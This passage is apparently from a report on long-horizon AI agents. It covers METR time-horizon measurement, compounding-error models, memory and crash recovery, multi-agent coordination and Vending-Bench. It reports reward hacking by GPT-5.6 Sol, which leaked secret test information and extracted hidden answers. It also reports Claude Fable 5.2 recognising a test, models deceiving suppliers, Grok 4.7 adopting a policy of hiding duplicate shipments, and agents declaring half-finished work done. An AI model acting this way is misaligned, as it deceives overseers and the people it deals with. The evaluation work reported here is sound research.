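The software that runs the test has a smaller effect. METR moved its evaluations from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. On the old set of tasks, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes after the move, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes. Most of this could be chance, but GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, performed measurably better under Vivaria. METR suspects that Vivaria's harness, including the prompts, suited them slightly better.

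### How well people's times measure difficulty

Every time horizon depends on how long the tasks take people, and those times are least certain for the longest tasks. When METR published the 228-task suite, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. So few were timed because timing four experts on a 20-hour task takes at least two weeks of paid work, and some of them will fail the task.

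METR compared people's times with each other and with estimates it had made before anyone attempted the task. It concluded that about 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose length was overestimated, which would make the horizons of the best models too long. METR roughly estimated that correcting for this would shorten those horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from no change to 60%.

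*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, found an error in the opposite direction. METR leaves out failed human attempts, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This is probably because someone who gives up on a task after ten hours shows that it takes longer than the successful times suggest. This correction and METR's can't simply be added together, since they rest on different assumptions, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

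ErnestScribbler's main result is that the doubling time is much more robust than the horizons. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This is because an error that doubled every human time would also double every model's horizon, so the doubling time would stay the same.

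The doubling time would change only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler describes one way this could happen, which the public data could not rule out. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest experts, those tasks would look too short relative to the easy ones. Horizons would then be growing faster than the chart shows.

Nguyen and Fithian examined the assumption that human time measures difficulty equally well at every task length. They used item-response theory, a set of methods examiners use to estimate how hard each question is from who answers it correctly. From the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks, they estimated how difficult each task was for AI and compared that with how long the task took people.

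Overall, tasks that took people longer were also harder for the models. But between 2 and 30 minutes this relationship almost disappeared, so a task that took a person 25 minutes was barely harder for AI than one that took 3. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

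This mostly affects the early part of the chart, since models of the GPT-4 generation had horizons within that range. For the strongest models in the data, Nguyen and Fithian's method and METR's gave nearly the same estimates. Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's by all 12 scores they used. They do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from the tasks it passed, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published time horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the pair's own time horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good measure of models' ability at tasks of this kind, but converting that ability into hours of human work is less reliable.

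The conversion matters more now that METR has added much longer tasks. A month before the November update, Nguyen and Fithian thought it would be difficult to extend the suite beyond 30 hours, and warned that the relationship between human time and difficulty might be unusually flat or steep there. If 200-hour tasks are hardly harder for an agent than 20-hour ones, a modest improvement could raise horizons sharply, but if they are much harder, progress could appear to stall. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time with each new set of estimates so that readers can check this.

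### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

All of these analyses assume that the agent did the task in every run marked as a pass. But an agent can get a high score through reward hacking, which means exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing what was asked. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much this can change the result.

METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness.

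The time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Too far beyond the suite to be reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At the doubling time reported in November 2026, an increase that large would take more than 16 months.

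Each treatment has a drawback. Counting cheating as success is the hardest to defend, because an agent can find the hidden answer to a 20-hour task without having the skill to do the task. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is more than a year of continuous work. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate what the model could have done without cheating. But it is the most useful treatment for someone deciding whether to use the agent, because if the agent tampers with a company's acceptance tests, the company gets software that passes the tests and still doesn't work.

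METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It also noted that the wording of the instructions and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Telling a model more clearly what is forbidden might therefore change its measured horizon without changing its skill.

METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark results that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better at software and research tasks than the best existing models. METR carried out the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but also that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

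## Why success falls as tasks get longer

Agents pass most of METR's short tasks and fail most of its long ones. The usual explanation is compounding error. A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, and a single mistake can ruin the result. A short formula based on this idea gives the accuracy an agent would need at each step. The formula assumes that agents never fix their mistakes, and the required accuracy changes a great deal when they do.

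### Mistakes that nobody repairs

Suppose a task takes n steps and the agent gets each step right with probability p. Suppose also that mistakes at different steps are independent and that any one of them makes the run fail. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, the chance for three is p × p × p, and so on, so for the whole run:

success = p^n

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. The per-step accuracy needed for a given success rate is the nth root of that rate, where n is the number of steps. A 90% success rate over 100 steps requires a per-step accuracy of 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.89%, which allows roughly one mistake in 950 steps.

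| Steps done correctly | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The same values recur along the diagonals because, when mistakes are rare, success depends almost entirely on the expected number of mistakes in the whole run. A run with one expected mistake succeeds 37% of the time, and a run with 0.1 expected mistakes succeeds 90% of the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets an agent do tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. This is easy to miss in tests of short tasks. The refund agent, which makes three tool calls, would succeed 97% of the time with 99% accuracy per call and 99.7% of the time with 99.9% accuracy, and a shop might not notice the difference.

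The assumptions are often wrong in practice. Many steps don't have to be right. A search that finds nothing, for example, may only waste a few seconds. Mistakes also tend to cluster because, as Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) point out in *Beyond pass@1*, a confused agent tends to stay confused. Clustering can raise the success rate even if the average accuracy stays the same. If an agent averages one mistake per 100 steps and its mistakes are independent, it will complete 37% of 100-step runs without a mistake. If its mistakes come in bursts of ten, it will complete about 90% without one, because only about one run in ten contains a burst. So average accuracy per step isn't enough to predict how often whole runs succeed.

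### Mistakes that the agent repairs

Let e be the chance of a mistake at each step, and r the share of mistakes that the agent notices and repairs before they affect the result. A step then leaves an unrepaired mistake with probability e(1 − r), and the formula becomes:

success = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and repairs none of its mistakes, it succeeds at a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, the chance of an unrepaired mistake falls to 0.1% per step and success rises to about 90%. Making a tenth as many mistakes would raise success by the same amount.

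Repairs take steps too, but these extra steps barely lower the success rate when mistakes are rare. If each repair in this example took five steps, the run would grow from 100 steps to about 105, and the success rate would fall by less than half a percentage point.

An agent has to repair a larger share of its mistakes as tasks get longer. To succeed 90% of the time, an agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has to repair about 89% of its mistakes over 100 steps, 98.9% over 1,000 steps and 99.9% over 10,000. Any fixed repair rate below 100% is too low for a long enough task.

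### A constant chance of failure per minute

Steps are awkward to count, because the same task can take one agent twenty steps and another eighty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then halves over a fixed length of task, in the same way that a radioactive substance decays:

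S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon, which Ord calls its half-life. The formula is p^n with each minute as a step. An agent with a half-life of one hour has about a 1.1% chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person.

Under this formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord uses this to explain how an agent can complete a day-long task and still fail a two-day one that is only "one day after another". How we divide the task also doesn't matter, since one 60-minute task has the same chance of success as six 10-minute tasks in a row.

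The half-life, T50, determines every other time horizon. The horizon for a success rate q is T50 × ln(q)/ln(0.5), so the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about another ten.

Ord also calculated that, with the seven-month doubling time METR reported in 2025, the 99% horizon would reach a given task length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026, the lag would be just under two years. Both estimates depend on the half-life formula being accurate.

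The formula explains why METR's 50% and 80% horizons grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 212 and 213 days in the 2025 data. If the chance of failure per minute halves, every horizon doubles. Ord plotted the formula against METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal comparison, that it fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curve, better for some agents and worse for others. It also needs only one number per agent instead of two. Ord tentatively suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks which all have to succeed, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

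### Comparing the half-life with METR's results

The prediction for the 80% horizon is the easiest to check. Ord gives METR's values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts, quotes those for GPT-5. Both models were among the best of 2025. The table also includes Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life | METR's 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
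|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Almost 4 hours | A little over 1 hour | About 0.1 |

METR's 80% horizon is shorter than predicted in all three cases. Kwa and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across the models in METR's original paper, where 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of 50% horizons. The value for Opus 4.6 is the least certain because its 50% horizon has a wide confidence interval, and the other curves METR tried could raise the ratio for a recent model to roughly 0.3. But neither would explain the shortfall in the older models.

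Differences between tasks probably explain much of why the failure rate does not appear constant. Ord pointed out in 2025 that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others, and that averaging over them would hide a constant failure rate even if every task had one.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks in a suite and eight hours on the other half. Overall, its 50% horizon is about 90 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.22, much closer to METR's results than to the 0.32 that a single constant failure rate would give, even though the failure rate is constant within each half of the suite. The agent also completes 25% of eight-hour tasks, whereas a single half-life of 90 minutes would give under 3%. Nearly all of its successes at that length come from the easier half of the suite.

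METR reported that on many tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 either passed every run or failed every run. This is good evidence that real tasks of the same length differ in how risky they are. If they were all equally risky, such consistent results would be rare. Even on a 90-minute task, the half-life formula gives GPT-5 only a 63% chance of passing each run, so it would pass all six runs about 6% of the time.

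A constant failure rate also doesn't fit tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rose over that range, but at a constant rate, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes would complete 93% of three-minute tasks and only 56% of 25-minute ones. Their statistical analysis therefore splits each task's difficulty into a part that depends on human time, a part shared with similar tasks, and a part specific to that task. The failure rate per minute varies even more outside METR's suite. Naam compares an extrapolation from METR's measure, which gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, with OpenAI's estimate for its own internal work, which comes to about 12 minutes. An unknown part of that gap is due to the extrapolation.

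Errors in the human completion times would have a similar effect. If some of METR's one-hour tasks would really take most experts 20 minutes and others three hours, success would appear to fall more gradually with task length, and the ratio would be lower.

### A failure rate that falls as tasks get longer

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the suggestion of a constant failure rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It adds one number, k, to the half-life formula:

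S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

Setting k to 1 gives the original half-life formula. When k is less than 1, the chance of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. As models improved, their overall failure rate fell, but k changed little.

The curves can have the same 50% horizon and still differ greatly at other task lengths. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 for METR's logistic curves, so the odds of success fall by about 45% each time task length doubles. The table compares a logistic curve with this slope to both of Ord's curves for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

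| | Constant failure rate | METR's average curve | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 8.7 minutes | 3 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 3 hours 13 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 50% horizon | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 23% | 20% |

We can't tell from the data which of the last two curves is right. According to Ord, METR's curve fits slightly better, but the Weibull curve is more plausible on general grounds. Ord says their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20, even more than in the table, and calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". A company that needs 99% success therefore can't work out from a published 50% horizon how long a task it can safely give an agent, and has to test the agent on its own tasks.

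People's success falls more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people completed about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than 20% of those lasting 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed only about 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, but he halves the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it.) The estimate of k for people is about 0.37. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the data may combine stronger and weaker experts, which would flatten the curve just as combining easy and hard tasks does.

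The falling failure rate is ambiguous in the same way for agents. An agent that gets through the difficult start of a task may be less likely to fail later, or the long tasks that agents complete may just be the easy ones. The pass rates behind these curves can't distinguish between these explanations because they show whether a run succeeded, not when it went wrong.

### Whether accuracy falls during a run

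*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025), an early experiment on individual steps, reported that models make more errors after seeing their own earlier errors. An agent's earlier output normally stays in its prompt, so one mistake could make the next more likely, in which case the steps would not be independent.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models in 10,664 runs on artificial tasks where software could check every step. In three of the four kinds of task, the model received a series of operations and had to track account balances, follow a changing variable or edit a short piece of text. In the fourth, it had to follow a hidden chain of links using a tool that revealed only the next link with each call.

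Averaged over the long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. The first mistake typically came about a third of the way through, and models rarely recovered from it. Much of the decline may come from earlier mistakes carrying forward, rather than from models getting worse at individual steps. If a model makes one wrong edit to a piece of text, all its later versions will be wrong even if it carries out every later edit perfectly.

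The chain-of-links results are easier to compare with the p^n formula, because under that formula doubling the number of links should square the success rate.

| Model | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links | 16 links, predicted from the result for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

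Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B did far worse at 16 links than independent mistakes would predict. GPT-4o-mini's success rate had already collapsed between four and eight links. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each, so the difference for DeepSeek-V3 could easily be chance. The two larger gaps are hard to explain by chance. Badly formatted output may have contributed to them. In 21% of all runs, a model at some point wrote something that the harness couldn't interpret as a valid action, and this happened more often in longer runs.

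Mittal also tested whether longer prompts caused the decline. Each time the number of operations doubled, the odds of success fell by half when the models had a shortened history and by about 36% when they had the full one. Putting all the operations into one message made no clear difference to the rate of decline. These results suggest that the number of dependent operations is the main cause. But the shortened history also removed some of the models' earlier work, so the comparison doesn't show that long prompts are harmless.

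The paper's projections for longer tasks are not usable. It reports an average accuracy of 0.61 per step and says it applies the p^n formula to that average. This would give a success rate of about 2% over eight steps and practically zero over 100, but the paper gives 42% for eight steps and projects 24% for 100. No single value of p fits both figures, because 42% at eight steps requires p to be about 0.90 and 24% at 100 steps requires about 0.986. The 0.61 average was also a poor starting point, since it includes steps taken after a run had already gone wrong. The models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so even the measured success rates are weak evidence about current agents.

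Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on more realistic work: 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing that would take a human from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs. The researchers divided each task into three to six weighted parts and gave credit for each part done correctly.

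On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 for the shortest group to 0.44 for the longest, but on document tasks it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. This is probably because the time a document task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps it involves. A person may need hours to read and compare five long specifications, while an agent can load them with a few tool calls. Khanal and colleagues had found in their pilot study that human time and the expected number of tool calls could differ considerably, so they recorded both.

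These scores come from different tasks, so they can't show whether an agent was less accurate late in a run than early in it. The parts of a long task are also bigger than those of a short one, and the ordinary compounding of mistakes within each part would lower the score too.

Khanal and colleagues looked for sudden breakdowns within runs, which they call meltdowns. Their detector examines the last five tool calls and flags a run when the mix of tools suddenly becomes disorderly. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, which the researchers attribute to those models' more ambitious strategies. The detector misses some breakdowns, such as when an agent calls the same tool over and over, because that pattern is orderly. It could also flag a good agent that has to try several tools in quick succession.

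There is fairly strong evidence that mistakes lead to more mistakes, but much weaker evidence that agents become worse at each step just because a run is long. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be on long tasks.

### Whether compounding errors rule out long tasks

People and ordinary computers complete very long tasks even though they too are imperfect at each step, so compounding error doesn't show, as some people conclude, that agents never will. Mittal calls eventual collapse "a mathematical certainty" because no tested model was perfectly accurate at each step on any nontrivial task. If the per-step accuracy p is fixed and below 1, the chance of getting all n steps right, p^n, does approach zero as n grows. But whether collapse comes at 16 steps or at 16 million depends on how many mistakes remain unrepaired.

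The failure rate also varies between models. Under the half-life formula, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.2% per minute of human work, and Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to about 0.1%. The formula is too simple for these figures to be precise, but the rate has clearly fallen. Kwa and colleagues attributed the progress up to early 2025 to better reasoning and tool use, and to greater reliability and self-awareness in carrying out tasks.

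The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a counterexample to the strong version of the claim. The final proof depends on 29,500 intermediate theorems. With only one attempt at each, the agents would have needed to succeed 99.998% of the time to have a 50% chance of finishing. They needed much less accuracy than that because Lean rejected faulty proofs and the agents could try again. In the formula, r was close to 1 for faulty proofs but lower for losing track of the project, which ended the first attempts.

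Compounding error is a serious obstacle when mistakes go unnoticed or when nobody can undo them. An agent that pays €400,000 to a fraudster may discover the mistake a minute later and still be unable to recover the money. In the payroll move, most mistakes can be fixed until the first payment, so the result depends on whether the checks catch them in time. If the agent makes 3,000 entries and gets one in a thousand wrong, it will make about three mistakes. If comparing the payslips catches two thirds of them, an average of one will be left, and there is a 63% chance that at least one will remain when the company pays its staff.

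## Keeping track of a task over hours and days

In the payroll move, the agent can trace a wrong payslip back to a tax code it misread two weeks earlier only if it still has a record of that work. By then, the full history of its tool calls, files and emails would probably be far too long for its context window, so the agent needs to store information outside the window and retrieve the relevant parts. It also has to be able to resume after crashes and long waits. A bigger job may need several agents.

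### Carrying information past the context window

Compaction, which replaces older history with a summary, typically keeps the goal, the main decisions and the current state of the work, but leaves out exact wording, tool results and reasons. The main danger is that the summary drops a constraint. Suppose the payroll manager says on the first day that the agent must not write to employees on parental leave. If the summary keeps the instruction to write to employees with gaps in their records but omits this exception, the agent can't tell from the prompt that the exception existed. A long run may need many compactions, each working from the last summary. A rule with a 98% chance of surviving each compaction has a 67% chance of surviving twenty. A harness can avoid this by storing standing instructions separately and adding them to the prompt in full every time.

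An agent can also write notes and task lists to files, which compaction doesn't touch. It might record which departments it has finished and why it chose a certain conversion rule. Anything it doesn't write down may disappear at the next compaction. Errors in these files can mislead the agent later. If it notes that everyone in the old system has a monthly salary, without marking this as an assumption, it may later treat it as settled, and twelve people on four-weekly pay will get the wrong amount. The agent may also tick off an item it has only half finished. Chen and colleagues list declaring a half-finished job done among the typical failures on long tasks, along with losing track of an earlier decision and drifting from the goal.

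With retrieval, the harness stores far more than the window can hold, such as every email and every earlier conversation, and searches the store for passages relevant to the current step. The agent can't use a passage that the search misses. A search for "missing bank details" may not find the rule about parental leave, or it may return an employee's old account number instead of the new one. Khanal and colleagues also found that adding memory hurt some of the open models they tested.

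Each new session starts with an empty context window, so the agent relies on a handover note, the task list and the work itself. Handover notes usually cover what is finished and what comes next, but they often leave out which approaches failed, so the next session may try them again. They can also be wrong. If the note lists 600 records as copied but the import stopped at 540, the next session may start comparing payslips with 60 people missing. Counting the records in the new system before continuing would expose the mistake.

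### Crashes, retries and waiting

The program that runs the loop can crash too. If it restarts from the beginning, it may repeat work, including payments. Durable execution is a way of running programs that prevents most of this repetition. As Prakash (2026) explains in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, the system records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program runs again, using the recorded results in place of the completed steps, and continues from where it stopped.

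Prakash's example is an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It gets quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. If the program crashes after the approval, it can restart and read the quotes and the approval from the record, so nobody has to ask the manager again. The record should include the model's choices, because if the model chooses a supplier again, it may not pick the one the manager approved.

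A crash can also happen after the supplier has received an order but before the harness has recorded that it was sent. The harness can't tell whether the order arrived, so it sends the order again. The usual protection is to give each request a unique label, called an idempotency key, so that the supplier's software can recognise and ignore a duplicate. This works in ordinary programs, where the second request is identical to the first. But if the harness has the model write the order again, the model may ask for 500 bearings the first time and two boxes of 250 the second. If the harness computes the label from the text of the order, the two labels will differ, and the supplier will ship both orders. To prevent this, the harness has to save the order and its label before sending them, then resend the saved copy after a crash without calling the model.

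Durable execution restores what the agent knew before the crash, but some of it may no longer be true. Prakash points out that the supplier may raise the price after the order, ask a question or never answer, and that messages can arrive late, twice or not at all. During the payroll move, employees will resign, change banks and get pay rises. An agent that resumes with a perfect record of the first week could still pay a salary into a closed account. The agent needs to recheck such facts just before acting on them. A manager's approval of one price also shouldn't count as approval of a higher one.

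### Dividing a task among agents

A single agent on a large task has to fit both the overall plan and the details of the current step into one context window. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin thinks this is why agents drift on long runs. Lin describes experiments at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, in which planner agents split the goal into parts and worker agents carry them out. A planner's window doesn't fill up with code, and a worker needs only the details of its own part. Lin suspects that this separation matters more than the speed gained by working in parallel, although the experiments did not test the two separately.

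Cursor's agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the internet or the original code. The company compared an old and a new version of its harness, using the same models in both. The table shows the results when Grok 4.5 did all the planning and work. A merge conflict occurs when agents make clashing changes to the same file.

| | Old harness | New harness |
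|---|---|---|
| Running time | Paused before two hours | Four hours |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages of code | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

In Cursor's old harness, planners that were unaware of each other designed the same component twice, and workers whose changes conflicted tended to overwrite each other's work or abandon their own. The new harness requires planners to make sure that no two branches of the work decide the same question. Agents record design decisions in shared documents, and a separate agent resolves merge conflicts. The Grok 4.5 run with the new harness passed 80% of a hidden set of test queries after four hours and later passed all of them. The old run used the same model, so the improvement came from the harness. But Cursor changed many parts of the harness at once, so we can't tell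 from the comparison which changes helped most.

### How the agents divided Fermat's Last Theorem

Poor coordination also ended the first attempts to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic solved the problem by moving the project to a platform called Prove2Me. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who directed the agents, had designed the platform with collaborators at Columbia University. The failed attempts still contributed about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate.

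Prove2Me stores the plan as a graph outside the agents' context windows. Each point, called a card, holds one mathematical statement and its proof, once an agent has found one. If a statement is too hard to prove directly, an agent can split it into smaller statements that together imply it. The agent can prove this implication straight away, and the platform marks the larger statement as proved once the smaller ones are proved. Other agents can look up which open statements are ready to work on and search plain-language descriptions of existing theorems. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab involved, describes the projects as "missions" that people and agents can tackle in parallel.

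An agent with an empty context window could therefore start work without knowing the project's history. Merging was also fairly easy, because each statement and each proof had its own file and agents didn't have to edit the same ones. Lean is unusually well suited to dividing work this way because an agent can rely on a proved theorem without reading the proof. In ordinary software, a worker often has to know how another part works as well as what it is supposed to do.

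The agents were poor at estimating how long work would take. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, their shared plan on the fifth morning allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, a major part of the proof. They finished it that evening. Another step that they expected to take weeks took two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. They also underestimated some work. One agent estimated a few days for a lemma whose proof needed a result that the project had estimated would take months. These errors did limited damage because the graph still showed which statements depended on which.

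Agents usually reviewed each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones. When the platform marked the final theorem as proved, it had only checked each proof separately, against the statements directly below it. The team recompiled every theorem the next morning and built them all as a single project the day after.

Dividing the work so finely also led to a lot of duplication. When Anthropic later had Claude assess the code, Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and that one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. The only mathematics people wrote for the run was the one-line statement of the goal, but they also decided to change platforms after the early failures, which may have been the most important decision in the project.

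Anthropic repeated the proof in November without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, which used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. The agents took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first run and wrote a proof one seventh as long. But Anthropic gave them a considerable head start: 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The second run is therefore good evidence that a newer model can coordinate a very large team with general tools, but weaker evidence that the agents could have planned the whole proof themselves.

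### When more agents help

Extra agents save time only on work that can be done in parallel. Suppose 50 of the payroll move's 80 hours go to converting separate employee records, and the other 30 go to steps that must happen in order. If each agent works at the same speed and coordination takes no time, ten agents need 35 hours and a hundred need 30.5. The second Fermat run was about nine times as fast as the first, with at least ten times as many agents, but because of the head start and the newer model, it's impossible to say how much the extra agents contributed.

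Searching for security flaws is easy to divide, because agents can look in different places. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents shared a forum and searched 15 open-source projects. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the study, reports that the group found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using about 6.5 million. The gap overstates the benefit of coordination, since about half of the group's flaws were outside the directories that the independent agents had to search. Within the same directories, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the two methods are useful together.

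Agents have more trouble when nobody is clearly in charge. Anthropic reports that they work together efficiently when one agent can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and result, but struggle when they have to work as long-lived peers with their own goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated users who shared resources such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Appointing a leader and clearly stating priorities helped the agents that shared a budget. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with the food orders.

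### Vending-Bench and Project Vend

Vending-Bench tests whether a single agent can run a simple business over a long period. In the original 2025 version, even the best models failed in some runs after misreading a delivery schedule or forgetting an order, and they rarely recovered. The failures had no clear link to when the context window filled up, so running out of context was probably not the main cause.

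The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the agent $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks, and its score is its final bank balance. A run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages and an average of 60 to 100 million output tokens. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, and reliable suppliers can go out of business.

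In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which earned less than the older Opus 5. A good strategy could earn an estimated $63,000, about four times what the best agent made.

Newer models largely avoid the early breakdowns on this test, at least near the top of the ranking. Andon Labs finds that the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate through the whole year. The harness may explain some of this improvement, since the second version also added better tools for notes and reminders. Breakdowns still occur elsewhere. Lin had to drop GPT-5.6 Sol from the SQLite experiment after it went into runaway spirals that no other model produced. Lin links the spirals to the model's sensitivity to prompt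 wording.

Low scores now often have other causes. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, relays Andon Labs' report that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November. The model recognised the test, recalled details from the paper about it, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. An agent can also be consistently wrong in its conduct. Andon Labs found that all three models it tested in September deceived suppliers, and that Grok 4.7 had made hiding duplicate shipments a written policy.

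Results with real customers are less impressive. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) reports that the agent could find suppliers, handle requests, set prices and manage stock, but the shop lost money in the first phase through an accumulation of mistakes and discounts that customers could exploit. The second phase went better, but the organisers had introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and additional roles at the same time, so nobody can tell which of these caused the improvement.

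In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent and run their own real businesses. In early December 2026, eight of the businesses on its page had made 11 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so these early results don't show much about the agents.

### Whether agents need to learn from experience

Summaries, notes and retrieval change what the model reads but not its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. An agent that has finished one payroll move starts the next with the same model and whatever notes it kept.

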